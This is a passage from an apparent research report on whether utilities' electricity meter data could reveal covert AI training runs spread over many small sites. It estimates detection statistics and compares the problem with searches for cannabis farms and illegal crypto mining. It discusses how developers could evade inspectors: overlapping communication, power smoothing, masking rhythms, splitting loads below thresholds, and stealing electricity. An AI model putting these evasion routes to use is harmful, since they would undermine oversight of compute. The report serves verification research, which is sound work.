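Without a run, each product has a standard deviation of σ². The products for different pairs and minutes are uncorrelated if the noise is independent, so their variances add:

spread = σ²·√(T·M²/2)

Dividing the shift by the spread, and writing γ for the swing-to-noise power ratio a²/σ², gives

d′ ≈ k²γ√T/(√2·M)

For the 500-site version of the example run, with a swing of 2 kW, γ is (2/5)² = 0.16. Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, whose square root is 360. In a region with a million customers, d′ is then about 10, roughly twice the 4.7 from the plain sum of daily residuals over the same period. All figures for the test are original calculations.

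The square of a total equals the sum of the individual squares plus twice the sum of the products of all pairs. The inspector can therefore measure how much the region's total load fluctuates from minute to minute, instead of calculating half a trillion products every minute. Independent noise gives the total a standard deviation of 5,000 kW. The covert sites add a common swing of 1,000 kW, which raises the standard deviation to 5,099 kW. This 2% increase is easy to measure with 129,600 readings.

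The number of sites therefore makes no difference. One chip at each of 10,000 sites would produce the same common swing of 1,000 kW, and the same d′, if all the sites paused together.

Ordinary meters, however, don't take readings often enough for this test. A 70-second pause lowers a 15-minute average by less than 1 kW, and d′ falls from about 10 to about 1.4, even if the noise in successive minutes is unrelated. An inspector would need one-minute readings, which utilities don't normally collect from a million customers.

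### How a tiny background correlation imitates a run

The d′ of 10 depends on the assumption that ordinary customers' short-term noise is independent. Only one pair in four million consists of two covert sites, so a very slight correlation among all the other pairs can have the same effect. The average background correlation that imitates the run is

ρ = k²γ/M²

For the region, this correlation is 4 × 10⁻⁸. It would result if every customer's load rose and fell together by one watt. Passing clouds, small changes in grid voltage and equipment timers set to the hour could easily cause a larger shared swing.

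An inspector could measure the background correlation in an earlier period and subtract it, but this helps only if the background stays almost constant. A strong background also makes the run harder to detect, even if the inspector knows the background exactly. Suppose the average correlation between customers is 0.001, which is too weak to notice between any two of them. In a region of a million customers, it would make the variance of the total about 1,000 times larger and reduce d′ from 10 to 0.01.

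The test is much less fragile on a short list of suspected sites, because covert pairs then make up a larger share of all pairs. In each row of the next table, the list is assumed to contain all 500 covert sites.

| Customers compared | d′ after 90 days, independent noise | Background correlation that imitates the run | Equivalent common swing per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 watt |
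| 100,000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 watts |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 200 watts |

On a list of 5,000 sites, a background correlation of 0.001 no longer prevents detection. The run would raise the average correlation from 0.001 to about 0.0026, which an inspector could recognize with even a rough idea of the normal level. This increase depends on the square of the number of covert sites on the list, so it shrinks quickly if the list misses some. With only 250 of the 500 covert sites on the list, the run would raise the correlation by 0.0004.

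The daily residuals can provide such a list. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculations, the 5,000 customers with the highest residuals averaged over 16 days would include about 460 of the 500 covert sites. Most of the others would be lawful businesses whose electricity use had risen by chance or for unrelated reasons. The timing test could then show whether a group of these 5,000 customers pause together.

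### Looking for individual pairs

For sites with 20 chips, testing each pair of customers separately works better than adding up the correlations of all pairs. With 90 days of one-minute readings, an inspector can estimate the correlation between two customers to within about 0.003. Two covert sites would have a correlation of about 0.14, so every covert pair would stand out from independent noise. An inspector could in principle search a whole region for such pairs. A slight correlation shared by all customers would affect this search far less than it would affect the sum.

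Ordinary businesses can also share timing patterns. Branches of a supermarket chain may run their refrigeration on identical schedules, and factories may use the same automatic controls. If one ordinary pair in a million had a correlation of at least 0.14, there would be 500,000 such pairs, four times the number of covert pairs. The covert sites would form a cluster in which every site correlates with every other, but so would the branches of a chain. Nobody has published a count of such clusters in one-minute data from businesses. An inspector with a list of 5,000 addresses can look into each cluster and rule out those with an obvious explanation, but doing so for a whole country would be far more work.

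The search for individual pairs also fails when the run is split very finely. With one chip per site, the swing is only 0.1 kW, and no pair stands out even after 90 days. The inspector then has to rely on the sum, which is sensitive to background correlation.

### Engineering changes that weaken the pattern

Developers have ordinary reasons to eliminate the pauses, since an idle chip earns nothing. They can do this by overlapping communication with computing. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments that the sites merge at different times, replacing one long exchange with several short ones, and the sites keep training during each exchange. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) also overlaps communication with computing, by applying the merged update late.

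Overlap could erase the pattern of pauses on good connections but leave much of it on slow ones. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that Streaming DiLoCo's developers recommend overlapping at most five steps, because longer delays make the model worse. A step took about 40 seconds in Covenant-72B, so five steps would last nearly three times as long as its 70-second exchange. In INTELLECT-1, five steps would last about 114 seconds, slightly longer than an exchange within the United States but only a quarter as long as a worldwide one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* found that overlap barely improved chip use at the low bandwidths it studied, and that training became unstable and failed when overlap was used without dividing the model into fragments.

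In asynchronous training, the sites never all pause together. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google system in which each group of chips trains without waiting for the others and exchanges fragments of the model in the background. A central program merges the updates as soon as enough groups have sent theirs. Google designed the system so that a single hardware failure wouldn't halt the whole run. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, sixteen decoupled groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single synchronized cluster that could drop failed parts and keep running. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes another method without a shared pause, in which sites exchange updates with only one or two others at a time and those with slow connections do fewer steps.

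Power smoothing is instead meant to protect the grid. NVIDIA warns that repeated power swings can cause resonance and stress equipment, and its GB200 systems let operators set a minimum power level for each chip. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their recorded job, energy use rose by 10.5%. They also tested software that gives idle chips extra work, and proposed batteries in the racks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster.

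Smoothing would badly weaken the timing test, because d′ depends on the square of the swing. If a chip's power fell by 10% during a pause instead of 80%, the swing would be an eighth as large and d′ would drop from 10 to 0.16. The power supply in *EasyRider*, however, spreads a sudden drop over only tens of seconds, which hides the rhythm of individual steps but would leave part of a pause visible if it lasted several minutes. A site that draws 20 kW also doesn't need to smooth its load to protect the grid, though its chips may have smoothing built in.

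Kryś and colleagues add that developers could deliberately mask their communication patterns. An inspector therefore can't treat the lack of a common rhythm as evidence that a group of sites is innocent. Overlap and smoothing don't hide the sites from the plain sum of residuals, and they may help the inspector slightly, because chips that never pause use more electricity.

### What researchers have tested

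No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether power readings can link separate sites to the same training run. In the closest work, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated readings from one meter at a single facility and looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training steps. Their detector uses a method from sonar to follow a rhythm that drifts, as real ones do when hardware slows down. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% when the rhythm drifted by 0.1 hertz. When simulated operators tried to disguise their training, the sonar-based detector detected at least 87% of runs over a day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

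These results don't carry over directly to small covert sites. The meter must take at least two readings a second, 120 times as many as the test above assumes, and metering at that rate might be practical only at a few suspected addresses. In the simulation, the main training job received 90% of the facility's peak computing power, while 20 chips in the back of a business might account for 10% of the load behind its meter. Kimpson and colleagues also caution that the detector responds to any load with a similar cycle, and that they had no measurements from a real facility with many chips.

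Other researchers describe similar gaps. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much computing an operator could hide behind a given power reading, and says it is an open question how tightly such sensors can constrain hidden computing. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that there is little real data on how data centers' power demand fluctuates.

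Researchers could do a first test across sites with an open project such as Covenant-72B, rather than a covert run. Participants could record their power use every minute, and researchers could mix those records with readings from ordinary businesses. The researchers could then measure the power swing that the participating sites share and the background correlation among the businesses. The calculations above rely on assumptions about both.

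## Errors and look-alike loads that more readings do not remove

Most of the detection rates so far assume independent errors, which average out as an inspector adds sites and days. Many real prediction errors don't, because they affect many sites at once or last a long time. For example, a heat wave lifts thousands of customers above their predictions on the same afternoon, and a new contract can keep a factory's load high for a year. Even with perfect readings, a covert site looks the same as a business that has lawfully installed equipment of the same size. The figures below are original calculations for the assumed region of a million customers, unless a source is named.

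### Errors that many customers share

The average correlation between two customers' errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. With M customers, each with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the summed residuals is

variance = Mσ²[1 + (M − 1)ρ]

With independent errors, the bracket equals 1. The extra term can be large because each customer's error can correlate with those of M − 1 others. In a region of a million customers, a ρ of one in a million doubles the variance. A ρ of 0.0001 would be too small to notice between any two customers, but it raises the bracket to 101. The standard deviation of the sum then rises from 20 megawatts to about 200, and the one-day d′ for the example run falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Even if the shared errors on different days are unrelated, 90 days of readings raise d′ to only 0.47, compared with 4.7 for independent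 errors.

The square root law also no longer holds when shared errors dominate. The spread of the sum is then about M·σ·√ρ, which grows in proportion to the number of customers. A developer can hide twice as much load in a region with twice as many customers, instead of 1.4 times as much. At a ρ of 0.0001 and a d′ of 0.5, a developer could hide about 100 watts per customer, ten times as much as with independent errors.

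### Measured forecasting errors

Records of load forecasts show whether a correlation of 0.0001 is realistic. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, used a year of meter readings from homes and small businesses served by PG&E, a Californian utility. They drew random groups ranging from one customer to 100,000, forecast each group's load and measured the error. Larger groups were easier to predict, but only up to a point. The errors followed a curve of the form

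error = √(α₀/W^p + α₁)

where W is the group's average load in kilowatts and the error is a percentage of that load. The term with W comes from independent errors and shrinks as the group grows. The constant α₁ sets a floor that no amount of pooling lowers. The next table applies their fitted curves to different levels of the grid.

| Group | Small businesses, one hour ahead | Homes, one day ahead |
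|---|---|---|
| One customer | 19% | 59% |
| 5 MW, about one feeder | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 50 MW, about one substation | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Floor for very large groups | 0.9% | 6.5% |

Grid operators' forecast errors are about as small as those in the business column. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, had an error rate of 1.17% for hourly peak loads in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026). Its errors were relatively high during a winter storm in late January 2026, when it overestimated the load. Such an overestimate lowers residuals across the whole region and can cancel out a covert load.

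Converting these percentages to megawatts requires an estimate of the assumed region's total load. Figures in the US Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* give an average draw of about 7.2 kW per commercial customer across New England, the Middle Atlantic states and the eastern Great Lakes states. A million such customers draw 7,200 megawatts. Factories would raise both that total and the errors in megawatts.

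| Error in the region's total | Basis | Error in megawatts | One-day d′ of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92% | Small businesses, one hour ahead | 66 | 0.15 |
| 1.17% | PJM's hourly peaks, November 2025 | 84 | 0.12 |
| 2.8% | Assumed correlation of 0.0001 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 6.47% | Homes, one day ahead | 466 | 0.02 |

The assumed correlation is a reasonable guess because it falls in the middle of the measured range. The fitted curve implies a much higher correlation between small businesses, about 0.002, but their individual errors are far smaller than the assumed 20 kW. Comparing errors in megawatts avoids that mismatch.

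The hour-ahead figures understate the error an inspector would face, because those forecasts use recent readings that already include the covert chips' load. An inspector needs predictions that don't depend on any readings taken during the run. In Sevlian and Rajagopal's tests on homes, the error floor rose from 1.3% one hour ahead to 5.3% two hours ahead and 10.9% four hours ahead.

Other factors help the inspector. Daily averages are easier to predict than single hours, and Sevlian and Rajagopal say that carefully tuned forecasts do clearly better than their 6.47%. Their hour-ahead floor ranged from 1.2% to 2.1% depending on the forecasting method, while the error for single customers hardly changed, so better models do reduce the shared error. The inspector also works after the fact and can use the actual weather. ERCOT (2025), the grid operator for most of Texas, publishes its model's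 average "backcast" error separately from its forecast error, and the backcast error is more relevant to an inspector. But to bring the one-day d′ back to about 0.5, the shared error would have to fall well below 20 megawatts, or 0.3% of the region's load, and none of these measured errors is close to that low.

### Comparing similar customers

Shared errors weaken a search for unusual sites much less than they weaken the sum. At a ρ of 0.0001, the shared error moves each customer's daily residual by only about 0.2 kW. In the four-day search for 500 sites, that would change the number of innocent customers above the 3σ line by about 44, on top of the ordinary spread of 37. The run's 79 extra customers would then be an excess of 1.4 standard deviations instead of 2.1.

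The inspector can recover most of this loss by comparing customers. If a heat wave raises every restaurant's load by about the same amount, subtracting the median residual of all restaurants removes that increase. Five hundred covert sites among a million customers barely move the median, so their loads stay visible. The inspector has to compare businesses of the same type in the same weather, because a hot day affects a restaurant and a workshop differently.

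Subtracting the median removes the shared error, but it also largely removes a load that the developer has divided thinly over many customers, because such a load looks like something they have in common. With one chip at each of 10,000 sites, the inspector loses most of the evidence this way. The plain sum earlier seemed to guarantee detection of the example run within 90 days, however finely the developer divided it, but with realistic shared errors it doesn't, even after the median is subtracted.

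Ruling out customers helps more than it did with independent errors. If the inspector can exclude 750,000 of the million customers without losing any covert site, the one-day d′ rises fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.2, whereas it would only double if errors were independent.

### Errors that last as long as the run

Averaging over days works only if the errors change from day to day. Sevlian, Patel and Rajagopal (2014) tested this for day-ahead forecasts in *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model*. At most 10% of the correlation they measured was between errors on different days, and they concluded that treating the errors as independent was reasonable.

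That result is less reassuring than it looks, because of how the forecaster works. It predicts each day's total from the totals of the preceding K days, each multiplied by a weight a, and from the temperature. Suppose a covert load s starts up and stays on. After K days it is part of every total that goes into the prediction, and the residual rises by only

s × (1 − sum of the weights)

If the forecaster's weights add up to 0.9, a load of 20 kW leaves a residual of 2 kW. Over 90 days, the d′ of the summed residuals would reach about 0.5 instead of 4.7, even with independent errors. The forecaster's errors look unrelated partly because it quickly adjusts to any lasting change, including the load from a covert site.

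An inspector therefore has to base the prediction only on readings from before the suspected start, and update only the weather and the calendar after that. Lawful changes in load then stay in the residuals, along with any covert training. The next table shows how the sum changes if each customer's errors fade gradually. It still leaves out shared errors.

| Correlation between one day's error and the next | Independent days that 90 days are worth | d′ of the sum after 90 days | Hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
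|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2.8 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 5% |

Errors that never fade limit how detectable a site can become. If a tenth of the variance at each meter comes from changes that last the whole period, such as an added night shift, the d′ of a single 20 kW site reaches 3.0 after 90 days and can't exceed 3.2 however long the inspector waits. If the errors were independent, d′ would reach 9.5 after 90 days. With an alarm threshold that allows one false alarm among a million customers, the inspector would find about 21 of the 500 sites after 90 days, compared with all of them if the errors were independent.

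A known start date eases this problem, and the inspector may get one from a missing shipment of chips or the date a rule took effect. The inspector can then compare each customer's average over the 90 days before that date with the average over the 90 days after it. Any lawful change that happened earlier is in both averages and cancels out, so only later changes remain. The comparison is somewhat less precise because the earlier average has its own errors. If the errors are independent, the d′ of the sum would fall from 4.7 to 3.4.

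No such comparison is possible for a site that was already running when its records began, or for a new account. In the eastern Great Lakes states, the number of commercial customers grew by 1.1% between 2023 and 2024. At that rate the region would have a net gain of about 2,600 customers in 90 days. The number of new accounts would be higher, because the net figure subtracts businesses that close.

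At least there are few new accounts. If the error in guessing how much power a business with no history needs has a spread of 100 kW, the combined error for 2,600 of them has a spread of 5.1 megawatts. If the whole example run were behind these meters, it would have a d′ of 2.0, or 1.0 if there were four times as many new accounts. Waiting doesn't improve either figure, because the error for each business stays the same every day.

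### The SNR wall

Radio engineers have studied the same limit in receivers that must decide whether a very faint signal is present. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) shows that small uncertainties about the noise create an "SNR wall", a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector can't be reliable no matter how long it collects data.

The simplest detector measures the average power it receives. With enough samples it can measure that average as precisely as anyone likes, but it must also know how much power the noise would produce alone. Suppose the receiver's makers can say only that the noise power lies between σ²/u and u·σ², where u is slightly more than 1. A receiver with quiet noise and a signal may then pick up exactly as much power as one with loud noise and no signal. This can happen whenever the signal's power is less than the gap between the two limits.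 Dividing the gap by σ² gives the wall:

SNR wall = u − 1/u

If the noise is uncertain by 10%, u is 1.1 and the wall is 0.19. The number of samples needed for a reliable decision grows without limit as the signal weakens toward this level. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same formula to brain recordings and recommends calculating the wall before trying to detect consciously controlled brain activity.

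For electricity, the uncertain quantity is the region's load without a covert run. If the inspector's prediction of this load can be too high or too low by a lasting amount B, a hidden load has to exceed 2B before the readings can prove it exists. A region with a 10-megawatt run and a prediction 5 megawatts too high shows the same 5-megawatt excess over the prediction as a region with no run and a prediction 5 megawatts too low. The next table gives the accuracy each earlier test requires.

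| Test | Effect of the example run, 500 sites | What the inspector must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of daily residuals | 10 MW more load | The region's average load to within 5 MW, or 0.07% |
| Customers above 3σ on day four | 79 more customers | The ordinary number above the line to within 3% |
| Customers above 3σ on day nine | 250 more customers | The ordinary number above the line to within 9% |
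| Minute-to-minute variation of the total | 4% more variance | The ordinary variance to within 2% |

The radio result applies almost unchanged to the timing test in the last row, because both compare a measured variance with an expected one. The requirement for the sum cannot be met at present, since measured forecast errors are more than ten times 0.07%. Waiting does help when counting customers, because the independent errors average out, so each covert site stands out more from the others and the required accuracy becomes easier to meet. Even 9% may be hard to achieve, however, because Sevlian and colleagues found that forecast errors followed a bell curve only for groups of about 500 customers or more, so the shape of the curve for single meters has to come from past readings.

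More sensors don't remove the wall. *SNR Wall Analysis* extends the radio result to many receivers working together and proves that the wall doesn't depend on their number. Changing the detection method may not remove it either. In *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved that a detector that looks for correlation in the received signals, instead of extra power, also has a wall. This wall comes from uncertainty about how the noise is correlated over time and between receivers. Comparing pairs of meters has the same weakness, since a tiny unknown correlation among ordinary customers can look like a training run.

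But Mariani, Giorgetti and Chiani (2011) proved in *SNR wall for energy detection* that the wall disappears if the receiver keeps measuring the noise and its noise estimate improves as the observation time grows. When the receiver has as many samples of pure noise as of the suspected signal, the signal has to be only about 1.4 times as strong as it would if the noise were known perfectly. The same factor applies when comparing the 90 days before a known start date with the 90 days after it.

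This reply helps an inspector only to the extent that past readings resemble present ones. A radio engineer can measure noise at a frequency where nobody is transmitting, and the noise will be much the same an hour later. A utility has years of readings, which may well show how many customers usually exceed 3σ in a quarter. But businesses open, close and change their equipment, so readings from 2023 can't predict the region's total load in 2026 to within 0.07%. Premises that inspectors have already visited and cleared could serve as a current sample of pure noise, but according to *SNR Wall Analysis*, the number of noise samples needed rises exponentially as the signal gets weaker.

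Tandra and Sahai's wall also assumes the worst case. An inspector who can say how likely each size of lasting error is will do somewhat better than fail completely. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, more readings can raise the example run's d′ to 2 at most. If the standard deviation is 72 megawatts, or 1% of the load, d′ can't exceed 0.14.

### Lawful loads that resemble a covert site

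Suppose the inspector solves all these problems and can identify every customer that has added a steady 20 kW. Most of them will be innocent. If 2% of the region's customers lawfully add such a load during the 90 days, the inspector will flag 20,000 innocent sites along with the 500 covert ones, so only about 2.4% of flagged sites will be covert. More days of readings would confirm that the loads are real, but not which ones are covert.

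The sum is also unreliable, because the inspector has to predict and subtract the 400 megawatts that those 20,000 customers add. A 10% error in that prediction is 40 megawatts, four times the example run's power draw.

The 2% is an assumption, and sales figures suggest it is too high. From EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill- Commercial* to the 2024 edition, commercial electricity use fell 0.6% in New England and rose 2.4% in the Middle Atlantic states and 3.2% in the eastern Great Lakes states. Total use across the three regions rose 2.3% in the year. At that rate, the assumed region would add about 40 megawatts in 90 days, a tenth of the assumed 400. An extra 20 kW is also nearly three times what the average commercial customer draws.

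However, these are net figures. A shop that closes offsets a workshop that expands, and more efficient lighting offsets new equipment elsewhere, but each customer whose use has risen still appears on the inspector's list. The real number of look-alike loads therefore probably lies between the rows of the next table. Nobody appears to have published a count of businesses that add a steady load of about this size.

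| Customers that lawfully add 20 kW in 90 days | Total lawful addition | Share of flagged sites that are covert | Forecast error that equals the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (2,000) | 40 MW | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5% (5,000) | 100 MW | 9% | 10% |
| 2% (20,000) | 400 MW | 2.4% | 2.5% |

PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026), a useful guide for the last column, compares forecast and actual peaks in July 2025 for large new loads such as data centers. In the Dominion zone in Virginia, the actual peak was 5,563 megawatts, 12% above the forecast of 4,970. In the Commonwealth Edison zone around Chicago, the peak was 14% above the forecast of 546 megawatts, and in the American Electric Power zone it was 2% below the forecast of 1,761. Dominion's error alone, 593 megawatts, equals the power draw of 59 example runs.

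An error of around 10% is therefore realistic, and may be optimistic. PJM's forecasters get their figures from the utilities that connect these customers, and much of the load already existed, whereas nobody asks a business such as a bakery to report new equipment. Even without look-alike loads, growth is hard to predict accurately enough for the sum. Misjudging the region's annual growth by 0.6 percentage points produces an error of 10 megawatts after 90 days, and the three regions' growth rates differed by almost four percentage points in the same year.

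### Telling lawful additions from covert ones

Finer metering removes the look-alike loads that vary over the day. Electric vehicle charging is one of the faster-growing examples. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) forecasts that peak charging demand on its grid will rise from 474 megawatts in 2025 to 636 in 2026 and 851 in 2027. The increase from 2026 to 2027 is more than 20 times the power of the example run. But chargers draw power only when cars are plugged in, so hourly readings easily separate them from chips, which run around the clock. If three-quarters of the 20,000 lawful additions follow such a daily pattern, 5,000 remain and the share of covert sites rises from 2.4% to 9%. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and companies that have installed their own servers would still be on the list.

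Hourly readings also help date a change. With a daily spread of 20 kW, an inspector can place the start of a 20 kW load only to within about ten days. Night readings with a spread of 8 kW would narrow that to about two days if the errors are independent. This makes a known start date much more useful. If the inspector knows that the run began in a particular week, only about 1,560 of the 20,000 lawful additions fall in the same week, and 24% of the remaining sites are covert. This assumes that all 500 covert sites started together, which the inspector may have no way of knowing. Finer readings don't reduce shared errors in the sum, because a heat wave changes the load by the same amount however often it is measured.

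Business records such as a building permit, an invoice for freezers or a larger payroll can explain why a customer's load rose, which helps with both look-alike loads and lasting errors. If records account for 95% of the 20,000 lawful additions and for none of the covert sites, a third of the remaining 1,500 sites are covert. If the starting week is also known, and the two kinds of evidence are unrelated, the share would be 87%. Records also supply some of the missing information about sites with no electricity history, such as the size and purpose of a new tenant's business.

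Sales records for the chips would be better still, but they are incomplete. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and much of the rest could probably be traced too. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, and the example run needs only 1% of those. Small facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, according to the same survey, so the 95% is optimistic for a back room with 20 chips. The owner of such a room may also have an innocent-looking explanation for the power.

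Inspectors who can visit sites may be able to use a list even if most of the sites flagged on it are false alarms. If 2.4% of the flagged sites are covert, visiting 122 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of reaching at least one covert site. Eight visits are enough if a third are covert.

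## Searches for hidden mining, cannabis growing and missing nuclear material

Nobody appears to have published a search for a split training run, but governments and utilities have searched for other small, scattered activities that use a lot of electricity. Cannabis growers run lamps and fans in ordinary houses, and bitcoin miners run racks of computers in empty shops. Nuclear inspectors face a related problem when they check whether a few kilograms of plutonium are missing from a large plant. These searches provide real figures on how many flagged sites turn out to be innocent and show how people respond once they know what inspectors measure.

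### A consumption limit for homes in British Columbia

In the early 2000s, police in British Columbia, Canada, had tips about far more indoor cannabis farms than they could raid. The city of Surrey had an estimated 2,000, and its police closed 257 of them in 2004. Such a farm can use two to five times as much electricity as a typical home, often through dangerous wiring. *Eliminating Residential Marijuana Grow Operations*, by Surrey's fire chief, Len Garis, describes how the city tried safety inspections as an alternative to prosecution.

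The city ran a 90-day trial in 2005. Privacy law did not let the utility, BC Hydro, volunteer a list of heavy users, so the inspection team started with 420 police tips and requested electricity records for the suspected addresses. The team then dealt with 126 homes and found unsafe wiring or stolen power in 119 of them. The other seven were using a lot of electricity for lawful reasons. The error rate was only 6%, but this was for tips and electricity records combined.

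A provincial law passed in May 2006 let cities start their searches from electricity records. The Government of British Columbia's *Electrical Safety Regulation* (2004), as amended that year, sets the threshold for listing a home at 93 kilowatt-hours a day, averaged over one billing cycle. This equals a constant load of 3.9 kW, about what three or four H100s draw. *Cracking down* (Mark, 2008) reports that BC Hydro sent Surrey a batch of addresses every two months, with 1,600 in the first and 1,300 in the second. The city made 127 cannabis farms safe in 2006 and doubled its team early the next year. Surrey Now-Leader's *Stamping out marijuana grows* reports that 445 were found in 2007.

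### How many listed homes were innocent

Many lawful homes exceed the limit of 93 kilowatt-hours a day. Swimming pools, air conditioners and a home's size can push its use over the limit. In the city of Nanaimo, 3,986 homes exceeded it in a single month, according to Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops*. That was about 12% of the city's 33,525 occupied dwellings. Surrey's first batch of homes was less than half that size, though Surrey is a much larger city. Electric heating in a cold month might explain part of the difference.

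Cities therefore had to narrow the lists before inspecting homes. Surrey received records for about 6,000 homes and selected about 1,000 for inspection, according to a reposted newspaper column, Media Awareness Project's *Fire Chief Turns Pot Hound*. The city's inspectors looked up building permits and floor plans, and noted whether a house had a pool.

Even after this screening, many inspections found no cannabis. Electricity Forum's *Innocent ratepayers caught in grow-op war* gives totals for ten municipalities between 2005 and 2009. Mission City Record's *PSIT review wraps up* gives totals for the district of Mission, which carried out inspections from 2008 to 2011.

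| Program | Homes inspected | Homes with signs of growing | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey trial, 2005, starting from police tips | 126 | 119 | 6% |
| Ten municipalities, 2005–2009 | 3,528 | 2,311 | 34% |
| Mission, 2008–2011 | 499 | 283 | 43% |

The true error rate in Mission was higher, because some of the 283 findings were wrong. The district reviewed nearly 70 cases in which owners had not paid the $5,200 inspection fee. Abbotsford News' *Mission says sorry, refunds 15 homeowners* reports that the district found insufficient evidence in 15 of them and apologized to the owners. Owners who refuse to pay are more likely than others to be innocent, so the share of mistakes was probably lower among all 283 findings than among the reviewed cases.

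These figures measure errors only among inspected homes, and the error rate of the original lists must have been much higher. If two-thirds of the 1,000 homes Surrey selected were cannabis farms, as in the ten municipalities, and none of the 5,000 it passed over were, then by this report's calculation only about 11% of the 6,000 listed homes were cannabis farms. Nobody knows the real share, because nobody inspected the other 5,000. An inspector looking for small AI sites can expect a similar problem, since at realistic base rates most flagged customers are innocent.

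Authorities also need a legal way to act on a list of suspected sites. In Surrey, British Columbia, the city cut off two residents' power after they refused to admit safety inspectors accompanied by police. In 2010 the province's Court of Appeal struck down the rules that let inspectors demand entry to a home on suspicion of cannabis growing, according to BCCLA (2010), a civil liberties group that had intervened in the case.

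### How growers responded to the limit

The number of cannabis farms that Surrey found each year fell from 445 in 2007 to between 100 and 150, and later to 82. Garis told the Surrey Now-Leader that he thought some growers were staying below the limit by planting smaller crops under more efficient lights. He believed that the number of farms had also fallen substantially, but could not say how many were left.

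Other growers began stealing electricity. Garis had warned in 2005 that growers might bypass their meters to avoid appearing as heavy users. Only about 20% of confirmed cases in the province involved theft between 1997 and 2003, but some years later a BC Hydro fact sheet put the share of growers stealing power at more than 60%.

The utility's estimate of the energy stolen by growers rose in the same period, from about 500 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kilowatt-hours) a year in 2006 to 850 in a later analysis (Reimer, 2016, *Letter from Greg Reimer*). Reimer, a BC Hydro executive, says theft rose dramatically after local governments gained access to the lists.

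BC Hydro's *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Business Case* (2011) assumes that growers used a total of 1,300 GWh a year, including stolen electricity. If so, the amount they paid for fell from 800 GWh a year to 450 GWh. The lists could reveal only paid-for electricity, so by this estimate they could no longer detect nearly half of the use they could once have detected, even though total use had not changed.

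These estimates warrant caution. BC Hydro expected $1.6 billion in benefits from new meters, including $732 million from theft detection, and a provincial politician, Adrian Dix, accused the company of inventing the estimates to justify the cost. Reimer denies this and says that three independent methods supported the original 500 GWh figure and that a university study confirmed the scale of the theft. Even if the estimates are right, theft could have risen for other reasons in the same years.

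Both responses have a counterpart in AI training. A developer that knows an alarm threshold can choose a smaller load for each site, and draft rules with a 16-chip limit already encourage this. An inspector can avoid depending on a single published limit by comparing each customer with its own history and adding up the residuals. Stealing electricity would remove a covert site from its customer's residual, but it would expose the site to a different and much more precise test.

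### Catching theft with local totals

BC Hydro looked for stolen power by comparing the electricity entering a small area with the total on the customers' meters there, the same check that a utility can make on a feeder. Four pilots from 2005 onward covered more than 800 homes and led the company to 22 thefts. BC Hydro reported that the comparison readily identified the part of the network where theft was occurring, but investigators then had to find the building.

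The method is sensitive because each area is small. Pilot areas averaged about 200 homes, which would draw about 260 kW in total if each used 31 kilowatt-hours a day, a third of the legal limit. If the company knew the wire losses and meter errors to within 1% of this load, the spread would be 2.6 kW, and the theft of 3.9 kW by one home would have a d′ of 1.5 on a single day. These calculations are original, and the 1% is an assumption.

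More important, the method compares two measurements of the same electricity. A heat wave raises both, so the difference barely changes, apart from somewhat higher losses in the wires. A region's pooled residuals lack this protection because they compare a measurement with a forecast.

BC Hydro extended the method after it installed smart meters across the province. It had found more than 2,600 thefts in the previous five years by what it called a time-consuming manual process, and it wanted to rely less on tips from the public. Reimer says the program cut theft by 1,139 GWh between 2012 and 2015, and BC Hydro later put the reduction at more than 80%. Both figures come from the company. They measure the fall in missing electricity, and part of that fall may come from growers who closed or went back to paying.

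### Illegal mining in Malaysia

Malaysia's search for bitcoin miners is larger and more recent, and mining equipment is more like AI hardware. Miners run computers that repeat one simple calculation day and night, and the first miner to find a valid answer earns new bitcoins. Like AI chips in training, these computers draw nearly constant power and turn all of it into heat.

In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry told Parliament that 13,827 premises had illegally used electricity for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* reports that this cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit. That is about $1.1 billion, or $80,000 per site.

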